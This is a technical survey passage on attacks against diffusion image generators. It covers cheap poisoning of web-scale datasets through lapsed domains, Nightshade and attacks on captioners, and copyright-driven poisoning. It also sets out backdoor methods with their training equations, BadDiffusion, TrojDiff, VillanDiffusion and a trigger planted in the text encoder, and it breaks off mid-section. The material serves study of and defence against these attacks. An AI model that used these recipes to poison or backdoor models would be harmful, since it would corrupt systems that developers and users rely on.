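# Attacks on diffusion models during training and at inference: poisoning, latent-space weaknesses and the extraction of training data

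## How diffusion models work and where they can be attacked

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove noise. To make a picture, it starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image is left. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2 all work this way. The method has spread from images to sound and video. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) also describes its spread to language models, which use it to produce text. A few large image generators do not use diffusion and instead build their output piece by piece in a fixed order.

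Attackers can interfere with a diffusion model during training by tampering with its training images or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They can also attack the finished model by choosing its inputs or extracting what it has stored. Both kinds of attack exploit the same few equations and the same four networks.

### Training and generation

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that later work follows. They took real images, scaled the pixel values from the usual range of 0 to 255 down to a range of −1 to 1, and added noise to each value with one calculation:

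x' = √a·x + √(1−a)·ε

Here x is the clean value, x' the noisy one, and ε a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number a depends on the timestep and sets how much noise is added. It falls from 1, where the image is unchanged, to nearly 0, where only noise remains.

For example, a bright pixel has the value x = 0.8 (about 230 on the old scale), the timestep has a = 0.64, and the random draw gives ε = 0.5. Then √a is 0.8 and √(1−a) is 0.6, so x' = 0.8·0.8 + 0.6·0.5 = 0.94. A neural network, the denoiser, receives this value, the other noisy pixels and the timestep, and its task is to output the noise, 0.5. Solving the equation for x then recovers the clean pixel: (0.94 − 0.6·0.5)/0.8 = 0.8. If the denoiser outputs 0.3 instead, the implied clean pixel is 0.95, which is too bright, and the squared error is (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04.

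Training makes that squared error small across all pixels, images, timesteps and draws of noise:

L = E‖ε − ε_θ(√a·x + √(1−a)·ε, t)‖²

where ε_θ is the denoiser with weights θ, t is the timestep and E stands for the average. Each training step picks an image, a timestep and some noise at random, computes the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Ho and colleagues had derived this from a longer expression, a bound on the likelihood of the data, in which every timestep carried its own weighting. Dropping the weighting gave better pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their FID fell from 13.51 to 3.17; FID measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones, so lower is better. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) still treats the simplified error as the standard loss.

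The training objective is a sum with one term for each training image, and both kinds of attacker exploit this. Adding images to the training data changes what the denoiser learns. An attacker who can compute the error for a particular image can also check whether it is suspiciously low, which suggests that the denoiser was trained on that image.

Generation runs in the opposite direction. The program draws initial noise, an array of random numbers, passes it to the denoiser, subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, and repeats. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, each of which computes

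xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − (βₜ/√(1−aₜ))·ε̂) / √(1−βₜ) + σₜ·z

with ε̂ for the denoiser's prediction and z for fresh random noise, which σₜ scales and the last step omits. The quantity βₜ is the bit of noise that separates one timestep from the next. It rises from 0.0001 to 0.02, and multiplying together all the values of 1−β up to timestep t gives a. On this schedule a reaches 0.64 near timestep 207, where β is about 0.004. Even with a perfect prediction, a single step there moves the pixel only from 0.94 to about 0.938, before the fresh noise goes in.

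Generation takes small steps because the network's early predictions are blurry. Near the start, almost nothing of an image is present, so a network that minimises squared error does best by predicting roughly the average of all the images that could lie under the noise. Each small correction narrows the possibilities for the next one.

Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, explain that the denoising diffusion implicit model, one of the later, faster samplers, can use every second timestep, which halves the work with some loss of quality. It can also leave out the fresh noise usually added during sampling, so that the initial noise and the prompt completely determine the picture. An attacker who controls the sampling can therefore choose the initial noise instead of drawing it at random.

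### The four networks of a latent diffusion model

Running diffusion directly on pixels takes a lot of computation. An image of 600 by 1,000 pixels has 1.8 million colour values (MIT lecture slides, 2026), and the denoiser has to output that many numbers at every step. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest pixel models would take 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor of the time. They proposed running the diffusion on a compressed code of the image instead. Stable Diffusion grew out of that work, and most current generators of images, sound and video use some kind of compressed code, according to the blog post *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025).

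First, the image encoder turns a picture into a small grid of numbers, called the code, that keeps the picture's layout. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and keeps 4 numbers at each position, according to the model card on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models. A 512×512×3 image, which has 786,432 values, becomes a 64×64×4 code with 16,384 values, 48 times fewer.

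This step discards less than the compression ratio suggests. *Generative modelling in latent space* shows codes from Stable Diffusion in which the animals are still recognisable by eye, and calls them "advanced pixels". The encoder mostly drops the exact details of fine texture, so a decoded field of grass still looks like grass, but its individual blades differ from the original. For the same reason, a latent diffusion model can return a picture that matches a training image very closely without matching it pixel for pixel. Newer systems shrink height and width further, by factors of 32 or even 64, and compensate by storing more numbers per position.

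The denoiser now works on codes instead of pixels, so its objective is the one above with the code z in place of x. In Stable Diffusion, the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that processes the grid at several resolutions and combines the results. Developers train the encoder and decoder beforehand and freeze them, so training the denoiser does not change how images are encoded.

A text encoder tells the denoiser what to draw. It converts the prompt into a list of vectors, and the denoiser consults them through a mechanism called cross-attention:

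Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

The queries Q come from the image code, the keys K and values V come from the prompt, and d is the length of a key. The model scores how relevant each part of the prompt is to each position in the image. The softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the sum of the prompt's values multiplied by those weights. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder together with the denoiser, but the first Stable Diffusion models use a fixed text encoder taken from CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, according to the model card for Hugging Face's *stable diffusion v1 1*. A developer who builds on a ready-made part like this also inherits whatever its supplier put into it.

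Last comes the decoder, which turns the finished code back into pixels in a single pass.

Of the four networks, the image encoder runs only on training images and on photographs that users supply for editing. To edit a photograph, the system encodes it, adds noise to the code and denoises it towards the prompt. When a user supplies only a prompt, generation starts from a random code and doesn't use the encoder. A doctored photograph can therefore reach the encoder through the training data or an editing request, but a doctored prompt cannot reach it. Researchers use "latent" for several things, including this code and the initial noise, so a claim that "the latent space" is weak is unclear unless it specifies which one.

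### When the attacker acts, and when the harm appears

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage at which the attacker mounts them. Readers can apply this division to any attack by asking when the attacker acts and when the harm appears.

The name of an attack depends only on when the attacker acts. In a training-time attack, the attacker acts before or during training, or during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data. In an inference-time attack, the attacker acts on a finished model through its inputs or sampling process, or by reading its weights. The timing of the harm would distinguish the two poorly, because nearly all harm appears when a model is in use. NIST makes a similar point about attacks that make a system unavailable or useless, which can begin at either stage but usually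 affect people after deployment.

Backdoors belong with training-time attacks, although the harm occurs when the model is used. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a particular pattern. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. In its chapter on predictive models, NIST calls backdoors the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the later inputs. For image generators, this overstates what the attacker must do, because other people can supply the trigger. Truong and colleagues describe attackers who publish the trigger so that anybody can use it, and triggers made of an ordinary word, which an innocent user will type sooner or later. We class backdoors by the planting because it is the one step that only the attacker can take, and without it the trigger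 has no special effect.

Extraction also doesn't fit neatly into the division between training-time and inference-time attacks. It counts as an inference-time attack because the attacker recovers a near-copy of a training image from a finished model, so both the attack and the harm occur during use. But it is possible only because the denoiser retained certain images closely enough during training to reproduce them. No attacker caused this, and training went as the developers intended. A filter at the point of use can stop a service from returning such an image, but the image remains in the weights, and a person with a private copy of the weights can run the model without the filter.

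Some techniques can be either training-time or inference-time attacks, depending on how the altered file is used. Truong and colleagues mention artists who add an adversarial perturbation, a small computed change, to their pictures so that a model fine-tuned on them produces garbled images instead of imitating the artist's style. This is a training-time attack, even though the artists are protecting their work. A similar perturbation on a photograph that somebody feeds to an image editor is an inference-time attack. By this definition, downloading open weights and fine-tuning the safeguards away is also a training-time attack, even though the developer finished training long before.

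### Attackers by access and by goal

What an attacker can do depends mostly on what the attacker can touch.

| Attacker | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor of data | Some of the training images and captions | The training objective, the weights, the rest of the data |
| Supplier of weights | The data, the objective and the resulting weights | What later users type, or how they fine-tune |
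| User who can only query | The prompt, sometimes an input image | The weights, the random noise, the steps in between |
| Holder of the weights | The prompt, the initial noise, every denoising step, further fine-tuning | The original training run |

An attacker can contribute training data without breaking into the developer's systems. Stable Diffusion v1 was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of links to captioned images on the web. NIST warns that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains in such a list and replace the images there. The list's publisher can include a cryptographic fingerprint of each file so that anyone who downloads it can detect a replacement, but this doesn't protect against images that were already poisoned when the list was published.

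A supplier of weights has far more power because it can change the training objective as well as the data. Truong and colleagues consider diffusion models especially exposed because developers train them on material from many open sources and people freely share finished models on platforms such as Hugging Face. Fine-tuning a downloaded model does not reliably remove backdoors, and NIST cites research in which they survived it.

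Attacks on finished models are usually described as black-box or white-box. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) defines these terms for image generators. A black-box attacker can send any prompt and see the resulting picture, but cannot control the random noise. A white-box attacker has the whole model, sets the noise, and can run the denoiser on any image. (NIST uses "white-box" more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data.) Stable Diffusion's weights are public, so an attacker can get white-box access by downloading them. Nasr and colleagues also assume that both attackers already know the captions of some training images, and they describe the result as a worst case for privacy. An attacker who doesn't know what is in the data has a harder task.

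Much of the research relies on gray-box access, in which the attacker cannot see the weights but does see the denoiser's output at each timestep. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven attacks for determining whether a given image was in the training data, and five of them need gray-box access. A service that returns only finished images does not provide this access, so the success rates of those five attacks do not carry over to it. All five backdoor attacks in the survey assume white-box access, which a supplier of weights is much more likely to have than a contributor of data.

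Some attackers want to spoil a model's output, so that its pictures are useless or wrong. In the clearest example, the attacker is the owner of a photograph who wants to protect it, and the victim is someone misusing the model to edit it. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, computed invisible perturbations that make Stable Diffusion's image encoder encode a photograph as if it were a plain grey picture, which makes edits of it unrealistic. They compared edits of protected and unprotected photographs by FID, where a high value here means that the protection worked. Random noise of the same strength scored 82.57, and the perturbation aimed at the encoder scored 130.6. A version computed through some of the denoising steps as well took more computation and scored 167.6.

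Other attackers want harmful output, such as sexual or violent images that the developer tried to block. NIST lists circumventing such restrictions as a separate attacker goal for generative models, called "misuse enablement", alongside the older categories of availability, integrity and privacy. The attacker is often a user who wants the images. Truong and colleagues also consider attackers who plant such images in someone else's model to damage the company that runs it. In that case, the output may surprise both the users and the company.

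The attacker's remaining goal is to learn about the training data. Nasr and colleagues rank three versions of this attack from strongest to weakest: extracting a training image, reconstructing the rest of an image from a known part, and membership inference, which only determines whether a given image was in the training data. Even membership inference can cause harm. If a hospital trains a model on patients with one disease, learning that a person's scan was in the data reveals their diagnosis. Membership inference also has legitimate uses, and Truong and colleagues suggest using it to check whether a developer has complied with data protection law.

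Surveys often sort attacks in ways that mix method with goal. Wei and colleagues put adversarial inputs under "robustness" and jailbreaks, inputs that get unsafe pictures past a filter, under "safety", although they note that jailbreaks usually use adversarial inputs. The same technique can therefore fall under either heading, depending on whether the attacker wants a wrong picture or a forbidden one.

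A separate line of research uses diffusion models to attack other systems. Alotaibi and Ahmed count eighteen papers that use them to craft images that fool image classifiers. These attacks target the classifier, so a high success rate is not evidence of a weakness in the diffusion model.

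## Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in a model's training data without controlling the training itself. For a model that learns from captioned images, the developer then minimises

Σ ℓ(θ; x, c) over the clean examples + Σ ℓ(θ; x′, c′) over the planted ones

where ℓ is the denoiser's squared error on an image x with caption c, and θ stands for the denoiser's weights. The attacker decides only what goes into the second sum. To do harm, the attacker has to get files into the dataset and then make a few terms count in a total that may have billions of them.

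### Getting pictures into a web dataset

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker's files are already in the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could put them there. They found a weakness in how these datasets are distributed. LAION-400M, a forerunner of LAION-5B, is also a list of links and captions, with 408 million entries. Each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the list was published. By then, some owners have let their domains expire, and whoever buys one can replace the pictures but not the captions.

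For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought domains that served 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. COYO-700M, a similar list, took nearly a year to collect, and by its release enough domains had lapsed that an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000. To find out whether people still download such lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, served no images and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

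They also searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures, which could be a sign that somebody had already done this. In one dataset, the only match was a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. The search covered data up to August 2022, so it can't rule out later attacks.

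Six of the ten datasets adopted cryptographic fingerprints after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. By April 2022, however, some 175 million images in LAION-400M no longer matched the originals, mostly for reasons that looked innocent. A strict fingerprint check would discard all of them along with any poisoned images.

The study's evidence on whether so small a share of the data could matter comes from CLIP, the kind of network that supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder. The researchers trained a CLIP model on LAION-400M after swapping in poisoned pictures on their own machines, using only web addresses they could have bought for $1,000. With 1,000 poisoned pictures, 0.00025% of the data, they changed the model's label for a chosen image 60% of the time. Mislabeling one picture is a much smaller change than altering what a generator draws whenever anybody asks for a dog,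 and the researchers did not try the attack on a diffusion model.

### When the harm follows the share of poison

Poisoning 0.01% of a dataset would do little harm if the harm were proportional to the poisoned share, as it was in one small experiment. In *Deceptive Diffusion*, Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) computed adversarial perturbations for the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and made a classifier misread 51,918 of them. They then trained a diffusion model on those perturbed images with their correct labels. This model learned the perturbations as part of the digits' appearance, and the classifier misread 93.6% of the new digits it generated, compared with 0.5% for a diffusion model trained on clean digits.

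Next they trained six models, replacing 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the clean images with attacked ones. The classifier's accuracy on the generated digits fell roughly in line with the share of attacked images. This is expected if a model reproduces the distribution of its training data, because a property present in a fraction p of the examples will then appear in about a fraction p of the output. The experiment used tiny grey images and tested the output on the classifier that the perturbations were computed to fool, so it provides little evidence about whether a different classifier or a person would be misled.

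The effect of poisoning on a prompt depends on the share of poisoned images among the training images relevant to that prompt. Most prompts have few relevant images, so an attacker needs fewer poisoned ones to reach a given share.

### Nightshade

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) built an attack, *Nightshade*, on this observation. They counted how often individual words appear in the captions of LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of about 600 million images from LAION-5B. More than 92% of the words they treated as concepts appeared with fewer than 0.04% of the images, or 240,000. Older work had suggested that a poisoner needs about 20% of the training set, but 20% of the images for a single concept is far fewer files. If a concept had 240,000 clean images, adding the 40,000 pictures that cost $60 would make about 14% of its images poisoned. However, a buyer of lapsed domains cannot choose the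 captions, and so cannot aim all the pictures at one word.

Suppose the attacker wants requests for dogs to produce cats. The crude method is to caption photographs of cats as dogs. This works, but it takes several hundred to a thousand pictures, and anybody who compares the pictures with their captions will notice. Nightshade goes about it differently:

1. The attacker collects real photographs of dogs whose captions are mainly about dogs.
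2. An image generator produces typical pictures of cats, to serve as targets.
3. For each dog photograph x and cat picture xₐ, the attacker computes a perturbation δ that makes the distance between F(x + δ) and F(xₐ) as small as possible, while keeping the visible change below a fixed limit. Here F is the image encoder of a diffusion model that the attacker has a copy of.
4. The attacker posts the altered photographs with their original captions and waits for somebody to scrape them.

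A person who checks the dataset sees a dog with a caption about a dog. But the denoiser works on codes, and this photograph's code is close to that of a cat, so the denoiser learns to connect cats with the word "dog". Using generated cats helps because they resemble one another, so all the poisoned examples push the weights in the same direction. Ordinary photographs of cats vary so much that their effects partly cancel.

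Shan and colleagues tested poisoning on four models. They trained one latent diffusion model from scratch on a million captioned images, and further trained Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd on 100,000 clean images each, with poisoned images mixed in. Fewer than 100 poisoned images could corrupt a prompt in SDXL, then the newest Stable Diffusion model.

Among 100,000 images, a concept that appears in 0.04% of captions has about 40 clean examples, so 100 poisoned images outnumber them. But SDXL had already learned what a dog looks like from a much larger dataset, and the poisoned images had to overcome that. Neither fact is enough to estimate reliably how many poisoned images would have the same effect in a full training run on billions of pictures. The model trained from scratch comes closest to that situation, but its dataset was still thousands of times smaller.

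The damage also spreads to related prompts. Poisoning "dog" changes what the model draws for "puppy" and "husky", because the text encoder gives related words similar vectors and the denoiser responds to them similarly. In SDXL with 100 poisoned images, the attack's success rate was about 85% for the poisoned concept, 75% for its nearest neighbours, 20% for concepts further away and 5% for unrelated ones. The damage can also reach concepts with looser links than shared meaning. Poisoning "fantasy art" damaged pictures of dragons and pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy illustrator. A developer therefore can't undo the attack by blocking a single word.

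When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL at once, image quality fell for every prompt, including unpoisoned ones, and FID rose from about 15 to about 40. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses this collapse, called implosion, which comes from training a model on many contradictory pairings of words and images. Implosion suits an attacker who wants to ruin a model, but it hinders one who wants to plant hidden behaviour, because bad images attract attention. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) is about how to plant many concepts without causing implosion.

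### Newer models write their own captions

*On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the documentation of 13 image generators, ten of which gave some account of their training data. Among those ten, every model from DALL-E 3 (2023) onwards was trained on captions written by a vision-language model, a network that describes pictures in words. These captions replace any text the attacker supplied, so a photograph of a cat posted as a dog goes into training labelled as a cat. Nightshade's images keep their intended captions, because the captioner still describes a perturbed image of a dog as a dog, as the attacker wanted.

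Wu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Nightshade, attacked the captioner instead. Their calculation has the same form as Nightshade's but uses the captioner's image features rather than the diffusion model's. They alter a picture of a statue until the captioner describes it as a cat, so the developer's own software produces the mislabelled pair. Across three open captioners, the attack worked on 72% of images in one collection and 91% in another. A modified version also fooled commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft more than 73% of the time.

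They then fine-tuned image generators on the results. When prompted for a poisoned concept, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to draw it 95% of the time, SDXL 94% and FLUX, a 2024 model with a newer type of denoiser, 99%. The test counts a picture as a failure if a classifier doesn't recognise it as the requested thing, and a clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 fails about 9% of the time. Training FLUX on photographs with captions changed by hand produced a 100% failure rate, so on that model the perturbation added nothing to the effect of the wrong caption.

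These tests used a high proportion of poisoned data. Of the 12,500 pairs in the fine-tuning data, 3,125 (a quarter) were poisoned, spread over 25 concepts. The researchers also included only poisoned images that had already fooled the captioner. Even with 25 poisoned images per concept, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed more than 60% of the time. The one model they trained from scratch, Stable Diffusion 1.5, failed 97% of the time with 2.5% of its data poisoned.

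The two studies disagree about whether Nightshade's images work on models other than the one they were made for. In the 2023 experiments, most attacks computed on one of the four models worked on the others. Wu and colleagues now write that such images are likely to have little effect on other models, because the attacker has to know how the target model represents pictures. If they are right, images that an artist treats with Nightshade today will probably have little effect on the next generation of models unless those models resemble the one the tool was built on.

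Most measurements of poisoning still come from versions of Stable Diffusion released in 2022 and 2023, and even FLUX dates from August 2024. The experiments also rely heavily on fine-tuning. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes existing poisoning attacks on image generators as largely confined to that stage, where a small dataset gives each poisoned image more influence.

### Making a model draw a particular picture

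An attacker may want the model to produce a specific image. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023) tested this with hateful memes. With a few poisoned examples in the training data, a harmless prompt for a photograph of a cat produced a recognisable cat with traces of the meme. As the researchers added more, the cat almost disappeared and the output closely resembled the meme. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) poisoned the data so that a model adds a company's logo to its images without being prompted to.

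*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes SilentBadDiffusion, an attack by someone who owns the copyright in a picture and wants to sue a model's developer. The developer has taken care to leave the picture out of the training data. The attacker tries to make the model reproduce it by planting other images that don't themselves infringe copyright.

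The method splits the picture into its main elements, about five on average. A language model that can process images identifies the elements and gives each a short descriptive phrase, and segmentation software cuts them out. For each element, another model writes captions that contain its phrase, and an inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of an image, generates a new scene around the element to match the caption. If the result is too similar to the original, the attacker generates another. Each planted image shows one piece of the picture in an unrelated setting, with an accurate caption. After training, a prompt that combines all the phrases makes the model reassemble the picture. Because only such prompts have this effect, the attack is also a backdoor, although the attacker controls only the data.

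To decide whether an output counted as a copy, the researchers used SSCD, a network that scores how likely one image is to be a copy of another, and set the bar at 0.5. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an average of 118 poisoned images per target and varied the number of clean ones:

| Clean images | Outputs that counted as copies | Share of poison |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25.17% | 2.34% |
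| 10,000 | 15.67% | 1.19% |
| 30,000 | 4.62% | 0.40% |
| 60,000 | 1.13% | 0.20% |

A copy rate of 1.13% is enough for this attacker, who can generate a hundred pictures and take the closest copy to court. But between the first and last rows of the table, the share of poisoned images drops by a factor of 12 and the copy rate by a factor of 22, so the table gives no reason to expect success in a dataset of hundreds of millions of images. The attack also needs most of its poisoned images to be in the training data. With 10,000 clean images and only 6 of the 118 poisoned ones, the model made no copies.

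For targets from a Pokémon dataset, the most similar planted image had an average similarity score of 0.44. Wang and colleagues count this as no infringement, and count an output scoring above 0.5 as a copy. These scores don't settle the legal question, because a court would not be bound by that threshold and might also consider who planted the images.

The claim in the paper's title rests on versions 1.1 to 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, which are successive training stages of one early model. With 10% of the data poisoned, the rate of copies rose from 18% in version 1.1 to 48% in version 1.4, then fell to 45% in version 1.5. The proposed explanation is that a model that is better at combining several described elements in one picture is also better at reassembling a picture that has been split into parts. This is plausible, but establishing it would require tests on later and different models.

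### The dispute over Nightshade as a defence

Nightshade's developers offer it free to artists. The same group earlier released Glaze, which is meant to stop models from imitating an artist's style. The two tools together have had almost nine million downloads, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*. In the technical sense, the artists are the attackers, and the model they damage belongs to a company that took their work without asking.

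Nightshade's developers argue that artists have no other leverage. An opt-out list or a do-not-crawl notice works only if the AI company chooses to respect it. Their stated goal, quoted in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), is to make unlicensed images more expensive to train on until buying a licence becomes the sensible choice, rather than "to break models". Ben Zhao, one of the developers, described the tool in the University of Chicago's *Fighting back against AI piracy* as a way to give copyright "a little bit of teeth". Shawn Shan, who led the work, conceded in The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023) that it cannot help with pictures that companies have already scraped.

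The main evidence against Nightshade comes from *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025). Anybody can download Nightshade and run it on their own pictures to get matched examples with and without the poison. LightShed learns from these examples what the perturbation looks like, then detects it in new images and subtracts it. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. A single LightShed model also detected perturbations from several tools.

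Removing the poison from a picture is a more serious problem for artists than detecting it. A company that detects a poisoned picture may discard it, which is what some artists want, but a company that removes the poison can train on the picture. Foerster warned in a statement from the University of Cambridge that artists who rely on Nightshade are still exposed to this.

The developers' argument from cost already allows for perturbations that can be removed. A perturbation only has to be expensive enough to deal with that scraped images are no longer free to use. Wu and colleagues make the same case about attacks on captioners. They expect each side to keep adapting to the other, which makes training on scraped images more expensive whichever side is ahead. They also found that images cleaned with the most effective method they tried got worse captions.

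The strength of this reply depends on how much it costs to clean the images, and the latest evidence suggests that it costs little. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-to-image generators, given a simple text instruction, remove protective perturbations without any special training. Across eight case studies and six protection schemes, they did better than purpose-built removal tools and left the images usable. The company can also clean an image scraped in 2024 with whatever tools exist when training starts. Nightshade's developers can release a stronger version, but that does not change the perturbations in images already scraped.

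## Backdoors planted in training or fine-tuning

A backdoor has to go unnoticed by most users, unlike Nightshade, which spoils a concept for everyone who asks for it. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho) describes two aims for the attacker, high utility (good images without the trigger) and high specificity (the chosen output with it). High utility matters because, in the paper's scenario, a user downloads a model, measures its image quality and keeps it if the quality matches what the supplier promised.

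Planted images alone rarely achieve both aims. SilentBadDiffusion, the copyright attack, does so using only data, but most backdoor attacks also rewrite the training objective or change the weights directly, so the attacker is usually someone who supplies the weights. The supplier can fine-tune somebody else's clean model and upload the result, which takes much less compute than training a model from scratch.

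### Backdoors in the noising process

BadDiffusion, which Chou and colleagues published in December 2022, changes the equation that adds noise to training images. Ordinary training uses

x' = √a·x + √(1−a)·ε

and for a chosen share of the examples, BadDiffusion uses

x' = √a·y + (1−√a)·r + √(1−a)·ε

Here y is the picture the attacker wants the model to produce, and r is a training image with the trigger stamped on it. When a is close to 1, x' is almost y. As a falls towards 0, y fades out and r fades in, until only r and full-strength noise remain. A denoiser that learns to reverse this process will turn noise containing the trigger into y.

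The correct output of the denoiser changes as well. For a clean example it is ε, and for a poisoned one it is

ε + k·r, where k = (1−√(1−β))·√(1−a)/β

Since β is small, k is very close to half of √(1−a). The extra term is needed because the sampler subtracts a little of the denoiser's output at every step. If the output contained only noise, the sampler would remove the noise and leave the triggered image behind.

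At the timestep from the earlier example, a = 0.64 and β is about 0.004. If a pixel is −0.5 in the attacker's picture and 1 in the triggered image, and ε = 0.5, the noisy value is 0.8·(−0.5) + 0.2·1 + 0.6·0.5 = 0.1. The denoiser has to output 0.5 + 0.3·1 = 0.8 instead of 0.5. The user's sampling program stays the same, and only the starting noise determines which kind of picture it produces.

On CIFAR-10, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model published by Google, using two triggers and several target pictures. Poisoning 5% of the training images was enough to plant the backdoor for most combinations of trigger and target. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of larger face photographs, they made a model turn noise containing a pair of eyeglasses into a picture of a cat, which required poisoning 20% of the images. These rates aren't directly comparable to those for ordinary poisoning, because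 here the attacker also dictates what the denoiser must output for each poisoned image.

Image quality without the trigger often improved. On the face photographs, FID was about 10% better than the original model's even with half the data poisoned. But the original model had not received the extra fine-tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the backdoor from that of more training.

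A practical weakness of the attack is that the trigger has to be in the initial noise, which the user's own program normally draws at random, so an outsider has no way to put it there. Inserting the trigger is easier when the model edits an existing image. Chou and colleagues also had the model repair damaged images, and it produced the target whenever the damaged image contained the trigger.

### Targets that vary, and other samplers

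Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, blend the trigger into the noise:

x' = √a·y + √(1−a)·(γ·ε + (1−γ)·δ)

where δ is the trigger image and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the final mixture is random. The target y can be a single picture, but it can also be a fresh example each time, from a class in the model's training data or from a class the model has never seen.

They tested all three kinds of target. For horses, a class within CIFAR-10, a classifier recognised 84.7% of the triggered outputs as horses, averaged over two types of trigger. This was close to the 90% it achieved on real test photographs of horses. For handwritten eights, a class from outside CIFAR-10, the rate was 99.6%. When the target was a single cartoon picture, the outputs matched it almost exactly, with a mean squared error of about 0.00001.

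Chen and colleagues compared the image quality of their backdoored models with that of a clean model that had received the same amount of fine-tuning, which is a fairer comparison than the one for BadDiffusion. On CIFAR-10, the clean model had an FID of 4.60, and the backdoored models scored between 4.59 and 4.81.

A backdoor meant to produce varied images needs randomness in its trigger, because a fixed patch gives the denoiser nothing from which to produce different pixels each time. When the trigger was a white patch with a little noise in it, 75.3% of the triggered outputs fell within the range of real handwritten eights, compared with 40.1% for a completely fixed patch, which also left a grey square in the corner.

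TrojDiff requires more of the attacker than BadDiffusion does. The denoiser is still trained to predict plain ε, so an ordinary sampler would not remove the trigger, and the attacker has to supply a modified sampler that subtracts it. An attacker who can replace the sampling program on a victim's computer would not need a backdoor to return any picture they liked, so the attack makes most sense when the attacker runs the sampling themselves.

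The inventors of BadDiffusion then looked for a version that works with ordinary samplers of many kinds. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, write the poisoned example as

x' = A·y + R·r + B·ε

where A and B are whatever amounts of image and noise the model's own schedule prescribes at that timestep, and R sets how much of the triggered image to add. BadDiffusion is the case with A = √a, R = 1−√a and B = √(1−a). The general form also covers models that never fade the image and only pile more noise on top.

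BadDiffusion performs poorly with many fast samplers because it is designed for samplers that add fresh noise at each step. Samplers that leave out the fresh noise subtract only about half as much of the denoiser's output per step, so they remove only about half of the triggered image. Doubling the extra term corrects this. In the worked example, the denoiser would then have to output 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. An attacker therefore has to decide before training which type of sampler the victims are likely to use.

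With this correction, a poison rate of about 10% was enough on CIFAR-10 across seven samplers. The face model again needed about 20%. Its FID also rose by 25% to 85%, which a user checking image quality might notice. Chou and colleagues expect that longer training would reduce the damage.

VillanDiffusion can also use words as triggers. The researchers fine-tuned the denoiser of Stable Diffusion v1.4, but not its text encoder, to draw a fixed picture whenever a caption ended in the trigger. Success depended on how much the trigger changed the vectors that the encoder produced for a caption. One trigger worked on captions of faces but did badly on captions of Pokémon, where the vectors were nearly the same with and without it. Because the denoiser receives only these vectors, it could not distinguish Pokémon captions with the trigger from those without it, and tended to draw the fixed picture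 about equally often for both.

### Backdoors in the text encoder

An attacker can avoid that problem by changing the text encoder instead of the denoiser. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) described this attack in November 2022, a month before BadDiffusion was published. The attack requires only a collection of English captions and no images.

The attacker starts with two copies of the clean encoder, freezes one, E, and trains the other, E*, to minimise

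L = average of d(E(w), E*(w)) + λ · average of d(E(target), E*(v with trigger))

Here w and v are ordinary captions, and d is a distance between two sets of vectors, based on the angle between them. The first term keeps the new encoder's output on normal prompts close to the original. The second trains the new encoder to turn a prompt containing the trigger into the vectors that the clean encoder gives for the attacker's target text, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. When a prompt contains the trigger, the clean denoiser receives the vectors for the target text and generates the image that text describes.

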